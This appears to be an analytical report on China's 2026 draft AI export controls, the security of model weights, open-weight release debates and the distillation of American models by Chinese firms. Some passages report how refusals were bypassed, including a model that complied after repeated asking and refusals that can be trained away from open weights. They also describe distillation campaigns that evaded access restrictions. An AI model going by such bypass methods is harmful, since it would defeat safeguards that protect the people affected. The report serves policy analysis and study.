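Only one source said that officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under China's national security law. The same source said officials had also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. Neither the ministries nor the three companies responded to Reuters, so these two claims are the weakest part of the account.

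Harsher penalties could deter an employee from selling a model, although a foreign intelligence officer outside China would have little to fear from a Chinese court. They could also backfire, because a company that discovered an accidental leak would have more reason to keep quiet about it if the leak were a national security offence.

Two of the sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, and about Washington using it against China. This worry would help explain why the authorities want to keep their own advanced models in China, but it is a reason to protect servers better as well as to limit exports.

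The rules that the ministry proposed in October do not restrict online access from abroad, and published accounts of them mention no new offence. Officials may have dropped these ideas after the talks or left them for other legislation.

### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's export catalogue. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that one part of the existing catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export, and a much longer part lists restricted technologies, which in practice need an export licence.

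According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The new draft is much broader, covering models, agents, chip designs and the software that runs large computing clusters.

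The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts 23 AI entries in the revision of China's technology export catalogue, six of them bans and 17 licence requirements. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the bans cover some AI-driven tools for creating malicious code, as well as high-performance agents used in defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure. They also cover models offered as services after training on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese data law.

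A separate entry requires a licence for models trained on "important data", a broader class of information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A company that keeps all the data in China could still need a licence to send the weights abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions, one for important data that is lawfully public and one for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data. If the share is counted in tokens, the second exception would allow 20 billion tokens of important data in a training set of 20 trillion. The developer must also show that the data did not substantially improve core research capability in its field and that the model does not reproduce it, and must take "necessary security measures".

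That last condition is the closest thing in the published accounts to a requirement to protect a model. It applies only to developers that use this exception, and the accounts do not specify which measures it requires.

### What counts as core technology

The draft requires a licence to export the "core technology" of the largest and most capable models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), underlying source code, the architecture design, and methods for making training or operation more efficient. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its training code to a foreign partner, even if it kept the weights at home.

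A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- **Training compute:** its training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- **Size:** it has at least two trillion parameters.
- **Ranking:** it is among the global top ten on a relevant measure at the time of export.

Bloomberg's account merges these tests with the entry on important data, but both law firms treat them as separate from it. A model can meet the size test even if it was not trained on any important data.

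The compute threshold matches those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's law SB 53. ChinaTalk, citing figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it as of 20 October. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

Chinese developers are more likely to meet the size threshold because many of them use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a fraction of a model's parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. A model that used all of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token would reach 10^26 operations after about 7 trillion tokens. If it used only 95 billion of them, it would need about 175 trillion tokens. A developer short of chips can therefore build a model well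 above the size threshold and far below the compute threshold.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, the number of requests a model receives worldwide, safety, training efficiency and possibly other measures. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms but does not specify which ranking to use. Rankings often differ, and a cheap model could be among the ten most used without being among the ten most capable.

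### Kimi K3 and a model half its size

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, so it meets the size test. It is not estimated to have reached the compute threshold, but meeting the size test is enough, regardless of its ranking.

However, the draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain, and Moonshot has already published K3's weights. The rule would therefore not cover the weights, and anyone abroad could keep using them. Moonshot's unpublished training code, intermediate checkpoints and efficiency methods would still count as core technology.

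A model with about one trillion parameters is harder to classify. If its training took 2 × 10^25 operations, it would meet neither the compute test nor the size test, so whether it needed a licence would depend on its rankings. If it ranked fifteenth in overall performance but ninth in worldwide requests, the draft, read literally, would require a licence. If newer models pushed it down to eleventh in requests by the next export, it would no longer need one, although the file and the harm a thief could do with it would be unchanged.

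Developers could also design models to stay below a threshold, for example by stopping just short of two trillion parameters, as ChinaTalk points out. But developers are planning larger models. Alibaba said in September that it would develop models with five to ten trillion parameters. The size test will therefore catch more models each year unless the ministry raises the threshold. The ministry says it will update the catalogue and remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

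### Six ways for a model to go abroad

The ministry's spokesperson answered questions about the draft on the day of its release. *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reproduces the answers in full. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports the central principle that an activity counts as an export if restricted technology moves out of China.

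The table applies this principle to a model that meets at least one of the three tests.

| Route | Who holds the weights abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use the model online while it runs in China | Nobody | Outside the controls |
| A customer runs a lightweight version on a phone or computer | The customer holds the lightweight version | Outside the controls, but "lightweight" is not defined |
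| The developer installs the model on its own cloud abroad | The developer | An export; automatic licensing may apply |
| A foreign customer or cloud company gets a copy to run | The customer or cloud company | An export that needs a licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Anyone | An export; automatic licensing may apply |
| Someone abroad uses weights that are already public | Anyone | Outside the controls |

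Automatic licensing still involves paperwork, but the ministry says exporters will essentially get clearance as soon as they file. The draft therefore treats a company that publishes its weights to the world more leniently than one that supplies a single foreign bank under contract. The ministry says this is meant to support open-source AI. The result is odd for a measure against copying, because the bank could at least promise to guard its copy.

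The treatment of foreign servers has more to do with security. The ministry describes a developer's own overseas cloud as relatively controllable and offers automatic licensing for it. A developer that handed its weights to a foreign cloud company would normally need an ordinary licence. This gives Chinese developers a reason to run their own data centres abroad, where they control physical access and choose the technicians.

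It is less clear how the rules would apply to training abroad, which Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly do in South-East Asia. Sending restricted source code to a foreign data centre would be an export, but the weights would be created abroad and might never be sent out of China. The draft also offers automatic licensing for joint research that uses foreign resources, but it is uncertain whether renting foreign chips would qualify.

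### Registration is in force, but the licence rules are not

Announcement 48 also created a temporary registration system, which applies from the day the announcement was released until the revised catalogue takes effect. An exporter of any listed technology must register before it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or lets a foreign party gain ownership or control of it. The ministry can require registration in other cases. Exporters must also register exports that had begun but were not finished by 16 October.

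ChinaTalk interprets the rule on foreign owners as a response to the sale of Manus. A similar sale would now have to be registered in advance. Once the catalogue takes effect, the government could block such a sale by refusing an export licence, without needing to use its powers over investment.

Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. According to *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service 經濟通, they report the parties, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases and to code shared between offices of the same company.

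The first public examples suggest that registration, which is not a licence, did not delay companies for long. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account of China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The statement did not name the models, and the government had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly.

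The consultation on the catalogue closed on 15 November 2026, and no final rules appear to have been published by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal, but this is weak evidence because the wording suggests that the law firm wrote the article before the consultation closed. On present evidence, exporters must register, but the proposed bans and licence requirements are not yet in force.

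### How much the controls help against theft

Export controls and travel restrictions on senior scientists do not make a Chinese developer's training cluster harder to hack. None of the measures described here requires a company to encrypt its weights, limit how fast data can leave its servers or reduce the number of employees who can copy a model.

The strongest security argument for China's travel restrictions is that they make AI researchers harder for foreign intelligence services to recruit or pressure, which RAND's experts saw as the most serious threat to algorithmic insights. A foreign service can approach a researcher more easily at a conference in California than at home in Hangzhou, but it can also contact researchers online or recruit them inside China. RAND also recommends travel restrictions to defend against leading states, but as one of many measures, and China has published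 no evidence that the companies have the others in place.

Export licensing can reduce the risk that a model's weights are stolen by limiting the number of copies abroad. To use invented numbers, suppose a thief has a 30% chance each year of breaking into a developer's main cluster in China, and a 3% chance at each of ten foreign sites that hold the same weights. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48%. Cutting the foreign sites to three lowers it to about 36%. But removing every foreign copy would still leave the 30% risk at home, so export controls are a poor substitute for securing the main cluster.

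The catalogue might also lead companies to identify their core technology and track who receives it, since they need to know both to determine whether they must register an export. This inventory would help a company decide who should have access, though the company could also complete the form and change nothing. The ministry's collected forms would also interest a foreign intelligence service, because they would show which technologies exist and who is about to receive them.

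The ministry could do more by attaching security conditions to licences, such as encryption at the foreign site or an outside inspection, but published accounts of the draft describe no such conditions. The ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. This suggests that diplomatic ties may matter more than how well the recipient protects its copy.

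Preventing theft may not be the main purpose of the controls. The spokesperson called the revision routine and said the AI controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Experts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, stressed national security and stopping the outflow of core technology. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that other countries depend on, which gives Beijing bargaining power. These aims are compatible, but they favour different decisions. A government that wanted bargaining power might license a powerful model to a friendly buyer with poor security, while one mainly worried about theft would refuse.

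### Costs to recruitment and foreign business

Travel restrictions make it less attractive to become important at a Chinese AI company. Bloomberg warned in May that they could make it harder to recruit and retain staff, and that engineers with international ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. Because officials choose whom to restrict based on importance, an ambitious engineer has a reason to leave before being chosen. Extending the rules to families makes staying even less attractive. Chinese researchers already working abroad may also hesitate to return.

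If enough researchers leave China early or stay abroad, the restrictions could move know-how out of the country, which is what they are meant to prevent. Nobody has published figures on departures since the restrictions began, so it is unclear whether this is happening. The restrictions might also make the companies less secure, since employees who resent them may be easier for outsiders to recruit.

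Among foreign businesses, the burden would fall most heavily on customers and cloud companies that run Chinese models on their own machines. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon Web Services. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thinks compliance requirements could delay or prevent such partnerships for the most capable open-weight models. Colville also says it remains unclear what the promised immediate clearance would mean in practice. The experience of DeepSeek and MiniMax gives some reason to expect quick clearance, but they went through registration rather than licensing.

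A foreign company that could not get a licensed copy could still use the model online. The weights would stay in China, but the company would have to send its data there, which a bank or hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to do. Some of these customers would probably choose an older Chinese model whose weights are already public, or buy from a competitor in another country. Chinese developers would lose this income, some of which they could have spent on security.

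The draft may also have encouraged faster releases in the short run, because it excludes technology that is already public. ChinaTalk sees this as an incentive for companies to publish their largest models before the final rules arrive. A developer that did so would avoid the licence requirement for those weights but could never withdraw them.

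## Publishing weights in place of guarding them

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish model weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI try to protect theirs from theft. The three companies' reasons for publishing are mostly commercial, though saving on security does not seem to be one of them. These reasons apply more to young companies behind the frontier than to large ones with established customers.

### Why some developers publish and others do not

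Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. Its director of product, Li Zixuan, thinks a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API" (quoted in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). A foreign business that runs the weights on its own machines does not have to send its data to China, and it keeps the model even if relations between the countries worsen. Developers have put more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen.

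A company short of computing power loses less by publishing its weights, because other firms can use their own chips to serve customers it would have turned away. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. Moonshot may also earn something from the firms that serve K3. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, a business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially.

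Open releases also attract staff and investors. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received had this effect. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage because others catch up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and the know-how they accumulate, in effect ranking algorithmic insights above weights.

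Larger companies have more to lose by publishing, which helps explain why ByteDance and Alibaba keep some of their best models closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press accounts of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which technical staff wanted to release all the weights and managers cared more about income from paid access. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* also treats Alibaba's choice as commercial, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their weights afterwards. Alibaba and ByteDance have large cloud or consumer businesses, so they probably need the publicity from open releases less and can serve more of the demand for their models themselves.

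In November 2026 Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, link recent changes in Chinese releases to the government's draft export rules. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Alibaba was already withholding the weights of top models before the ministry drafted the rules, so the wish for revenue alone could explain this decision.

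Some companies have become more open. Baidu, which had a closed strategy, now publishes some of its flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). American developers also publish models, but usually not their best ones. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched the closed GPT-5 in August 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 and GPT-5 scored 150.

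### What Moonshot published and what it kept

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. For those 11 days, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own service. A thief who took the weights on 20 July would have had them a week before everyone else, but the stolen copy would have been worthless once Moonshot published them.

Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about half a byte each, so the file is roughly 1.4 terabytes. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists the software that came with the model, and Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* describes what Moonshot held back.

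| Part of the work | Status after 27 July | What a thief could still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Public, under Moonshot's licence | Nothing |
| A 47-page report on training and infrastructure | Public | Nothing |
| Code that speeds up calculations, passes data between chips and runs agents | Partly public | The unpublished parts |
| Complete training data | Private | Material for training a rival model |
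| Parts of the training process | Private | Methods that carry over to later models |
| Intermediate versions saved during training | Not among the items reported as released | Clues to how the model developed, and a starting point for training it differently |
| Unreleased models, such as K3.1 Pro before its launch | Private | A newer model before anyone else has it |

Moonshot therefore has to guard each model's weights only until it publishes them, rather than for the model's whole useful life. Publication does little to reduce the protection Moonshot needs on any given day, because a company that keeps training always has an unreleased model to protect, and its training cluster needs the same defences whether or not it publishes.

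Publishing weights can make a developer's remaining secrets more useful to a thief. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, all the improvement came from post-training, the later stages of training that shape a base model's skills, and the new model more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. Someone who had stolen Z.ai's post-training methods and data could have tried them on the public GLM-5.2 weights. They would still have needed chips and skilled staff, but they would not have had to train a base model, which is the most expensive part of the work.

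A licence does not replace security. Moonshot can sue a cloud company that ignores its terms, but it has no practical way to enforce them against a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

### How far behind are the open models?

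Liang claims that a closed model's advantage is temporary. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Chinese models led the open-weight group in that period, so the figure is a fair estimate of the lag for Chinese developers that publish their weights. It does not cover the models that ByteDance and Alibaba keep closed.

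For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which no frontier model had been clearly better. The lag was the time between the two dates. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

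The 5% rule is a generous test. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. K2.6 could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro under the rule, but not if it had to score higher. That stricter requirement raises the average lag from four months to six.

Epoch AI also gives two reasons the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Closed developers do not always release their best models, and the index can include only models with enough public results.

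The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are four to seven months behind the frontier, while the open models it tested through most of 2025 were six to ten months behind. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

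AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability when it came out. On this test, DeepSeek lagged by more than the headline range suggests. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no defenders. It also warns that the results do not predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

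Even for a single model, GLM-5.2, estimates of the lag behind closed models range from about three months to seven. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index of general ability to match it to a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. These estimates are compatible because a model can be better at answering exam questions than at carrying out a long series of actions.

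Later estimates are towards the upper end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on hacking for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and about seven months on a furniture assembly test in September. The tests are different from the earlier ones, so this isn't good evidence that open models have fallen further behind since the spring.

Kimi K3 is similarly uneven. It scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, but in a joint British and American test it trailed them widely at exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, though it still beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private benchmarks, suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private ones may overstate it, because testers often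 run Chinese models through outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

Liang's estimate of the lag is longer than any of these tests suggest. Cheung and Wang report that he told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Benchmarks compare released models, while a shortage of chips also limits what developers can train next and how many people can use it. The lag in released models is more relevant to the value of guarding weights, since it shows how soon an outsider can download something comparable for free. A reasonable estimate of that lag is four to seven months, with the longer end more likely for hacking.

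### Arguments over open release

The clearest recent argument for open weights comes from Hugging Face, which used GLM 5.2 in its investigation after a commercial model's safeguards blocked its queries. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the model helped analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and that no sensitive data had to leave the company. A closed model with special access for investigators could have done the analysis too, but Hugging Face would have needed the supplier's approval first.

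Independence from suppliers has value even without an emergency, because the owner of a closed model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it, while a downloaded model stays as it is. Open models also put downward pressure on prices. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made less progress.

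Publishing weights allows only partial scrutiny, so scrutiny is a weaker argument for publishing them than it seems. Researchers can examine and alter published weights, and AISI says some of its own safety research depends on this. But Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can reproduce the model without the training data and code. Outsiders can use K3's weights to study how it behaves, but they must rely on Moonshot's own account for much of how it was made.

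The main argument against release is that no one can undo it. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous ability can block users, add filters or withdraw the model. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't do any of this to the copies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because someone with the weights can often train the refusals away. When V4-Pro refused a task, AISI got it to comply by asking again a few times, without any retraining.

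Some evidence links open weights to harm. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. Neither finding shows how much harm open weights add, since the hackers might have done the same with another model, and Epoch AI's work was research. But the $1,000 cost suggests that ordinary criminals could afford such attacks.

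A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale. This is true of someone working alone at home, since K3's weights alone would fill the memory of many high-end chips. The argument is weaker for organised crime, because a criminal group could rent the machines or pay a careless host for access, and AISI's $46 attack run shows how little a single attempt may cost.

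Developers have begun to look for compromises. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners evaluated it in the meantime. Z.ai also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Two weeks is enough to repair some flaws, but not to update the old software in every hospital and factory that runs it. The delay's effectiveness also depended on model security, since a thief who copied the weights in the first week could have used them before the repairs were ready.

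Tencent and Moonshot instead reduced the offensive hacking ability of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing them. This safeguard may last longer than trained refusals, because an outsider would have to teach the model a missing skill rather than unlock one it already has. A group with good data and enough chips might still manage it.

### Beijing's unresolved choice

In a speech on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster argues that the government has not decided how to balance these aims, and that people who heard only the first were wrong to conclude that China had committed itself to open weights. The government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, so it presumably did not think them too dangerous. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will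 change that judgment, because the state already watches its networks closely, but he thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

The government has its own reasons to favour publication. Chinese chip designers can adapt their products to a model whose weights they can study, which helps them compete with Nvidia. Cheung and Wang add that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on classified data, without a supplier that could cut them off. But a developer could also give a ministry a private copy without publishing the weights.

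Several Chinese legal experts want rules that depend on the model. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a roundtable that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May 2026:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology:** developers could release it after filing with the regulator.
- **Strategic and frontier technology:** developers would face export controls and have to pass a security assessment.
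- **Core technology that affects national security:** developers would in principle not release it, or would do so only within a tightly controlled group.

K3 would probably belong in the frontier tier, so Moonshot would have needed an assessment before 27 July. The ministry's October draft is more lenient, because it offers automatic licensing for open releases. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, would be much stricter and bar the release of any model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, her rule would have blocked the release of GLM-5.3, and perhaps of most models that are good at programming.

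Özcan and colleagues also recommend tiers, but they would base them on evidence that a release is safe, whereas Chen's tiers depend more on a technology's importance to the state. The two approaches could give different results for a very efficient training method, which might be strategically valuable but pose little direct danger, or for a mid-sized model with unusual knowledge of viruses, which might be dangerous but not strategically important.

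By late July, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public, but Cheung and Wang still describe it as a conversation among scholars and party media. If the government does adopt tiers, some developers will need much better security. Moonshot and Z.ai have so far been able to stop guarding their best-known models on release day. If they were banned from publishing top-tier models, they would have to guard the weights for as long as the models remained useful. Chen's proposal, as Cheung and Wang describe it, sets no standard for that protection.

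## Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can gain some of a closed model's abilities without having its weights. It sends the model questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them, a method called distillation. Guarding the weights does not prevent this, because the developer itself sends the answers to its customers.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, describes the usual approach when the teacher is a closed model such as GPT-5 or Claude. Someone assembles a set of questions, records the teacher's answers, and trains the student, which already has general language ability, to reproduce them.

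Training minimises the sum of *−log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)* over every token in every answer. Here *x* is the question, *yₜ* is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *q* is the probability that the student assigns to that token, given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. If the student assigns the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, the penalty for that token is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 80%, the penalty falls to 0.2.

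An outsider gets less information from the teacher than its owner does. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could choose. If the teacher gave one word 55% and another 40%, the owner can train the student on both figures, while a customer sees only the word the teacher chose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models do not reveal these probabilities, so distillation through a paid service loses the information in them.

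The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like the best ones. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher reads the student's attempts and comments on the mistakes. Feedback aimed at particular errors worked better than generic feedback, and the most useful kind changed as the student improved. A rival that trains this way needs the teacher throughout training, so losing its accounts halfway through would hurt it more than it would hurt a rival that had already collected a fixed set of answers.

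### What transfers and what does not

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how much a student model improves when it learns from a teacher model's text alone. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the student was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The table gives the student's scores before and after training with the paper's own rubric-based method.

| Test | Before | After |
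|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 24.2% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 20.8% | 58.8% |
| HMMT, February 2025 (contest mathematics) | 10.4% | 31.7% |
| HMMT, November 2025 (contest mathematics) | 7.1% | 41.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 83.3% | 84.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.2% | 85.3% |

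The student model, Qwen3-4B, became far better at contest mathematics and hardly changed at anything else. The mathematics result may overstate what it learned from GPT-5.2. The student ran with its own "thinking" mode switched off, so some of the gain could be skill it already had that the training brought out.

With the same teacher and student, the new technique raised the student's AIME 2024 score by 41 points, while an earlier one raised it by only 3. Because the gain depends so much on the method, the number of questions a rival has asked is a poor guide to how much its model has improved.

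A model's step-by-step reasoning seems to be especially valuable for copying it. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on solutions from Claude, GPT and Gemini models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Llama model scored under 1% before training and 3% after training on questions and final answers alone. When the training included step-by-step reasoning, it scored between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH test, final answers alone brought it to 11%, and the reasoning added only one to five points. The GSM8K starting score below 1% also suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in a usable form before training, which is easier to teach than mathematics.

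These student models were small, so the results may not carry over to a model with a trillion parameters. A large student has less to learn from simple examples but can probably learn more from difficult ones.

A distilled model only approximates its teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that distillation made a student harder to tell apart from its teacher but did not remove every detectable difference. The teacher's outputs do not include its architecture, its training data or most of the know-how behind it, and the student's developer still needs a capable base model, chips and skilled staff.

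It is unclear whether distilled models keep the original model's safeguards. Anthropic warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the default behaviour of Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched Claude's on the post's safety questions. Other Western frontier models also matched Claude, so the result is not evidence that K3 learned its caution from Claude.

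### Normal practice and disputed practice

AI companies regularly distil their own models, using a large, expensive model to train smaller ones that cost less to run. The developer has the large model's full output probabilities, can query it as much as its chips allow, and needs no one's permission. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method and says frontier labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their models for customers.

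Researchers in China have also written openly about distilling American models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can pay for one hard answer and then reuse it for training.

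The Chinese government encourages distillation in official documents as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but those documents contain no instruction to distil American models. According to Reuters, distillation is not illegal. The dispute is about permission, concealment and scale. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing systems, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation.

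### The accusations

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such campaigns in February 2026. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically and had found ways around the company's access restrictions. Google's threat researchers reported similar attempts against Gemini, which they said had increased over the previous year. Anthropic gave the most detailed figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes Anthropic's June letter to senators and White House officials, which alleged a larger campaign.

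The American government then made its own accusations. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. MeriTalk reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on 8 September that named six companies.

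| Date (2026) | Accuser | Accused | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges, aimed at reasoning and grading |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges, aimed at tool use, coding and vision |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding agents |
| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Automated collection of outputs despite access restrictions |
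| June | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between April and June |
| July | White House | Moonshot | Large-scale distillation of Fable for K3 |
| September | NSA, FBI and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024 |

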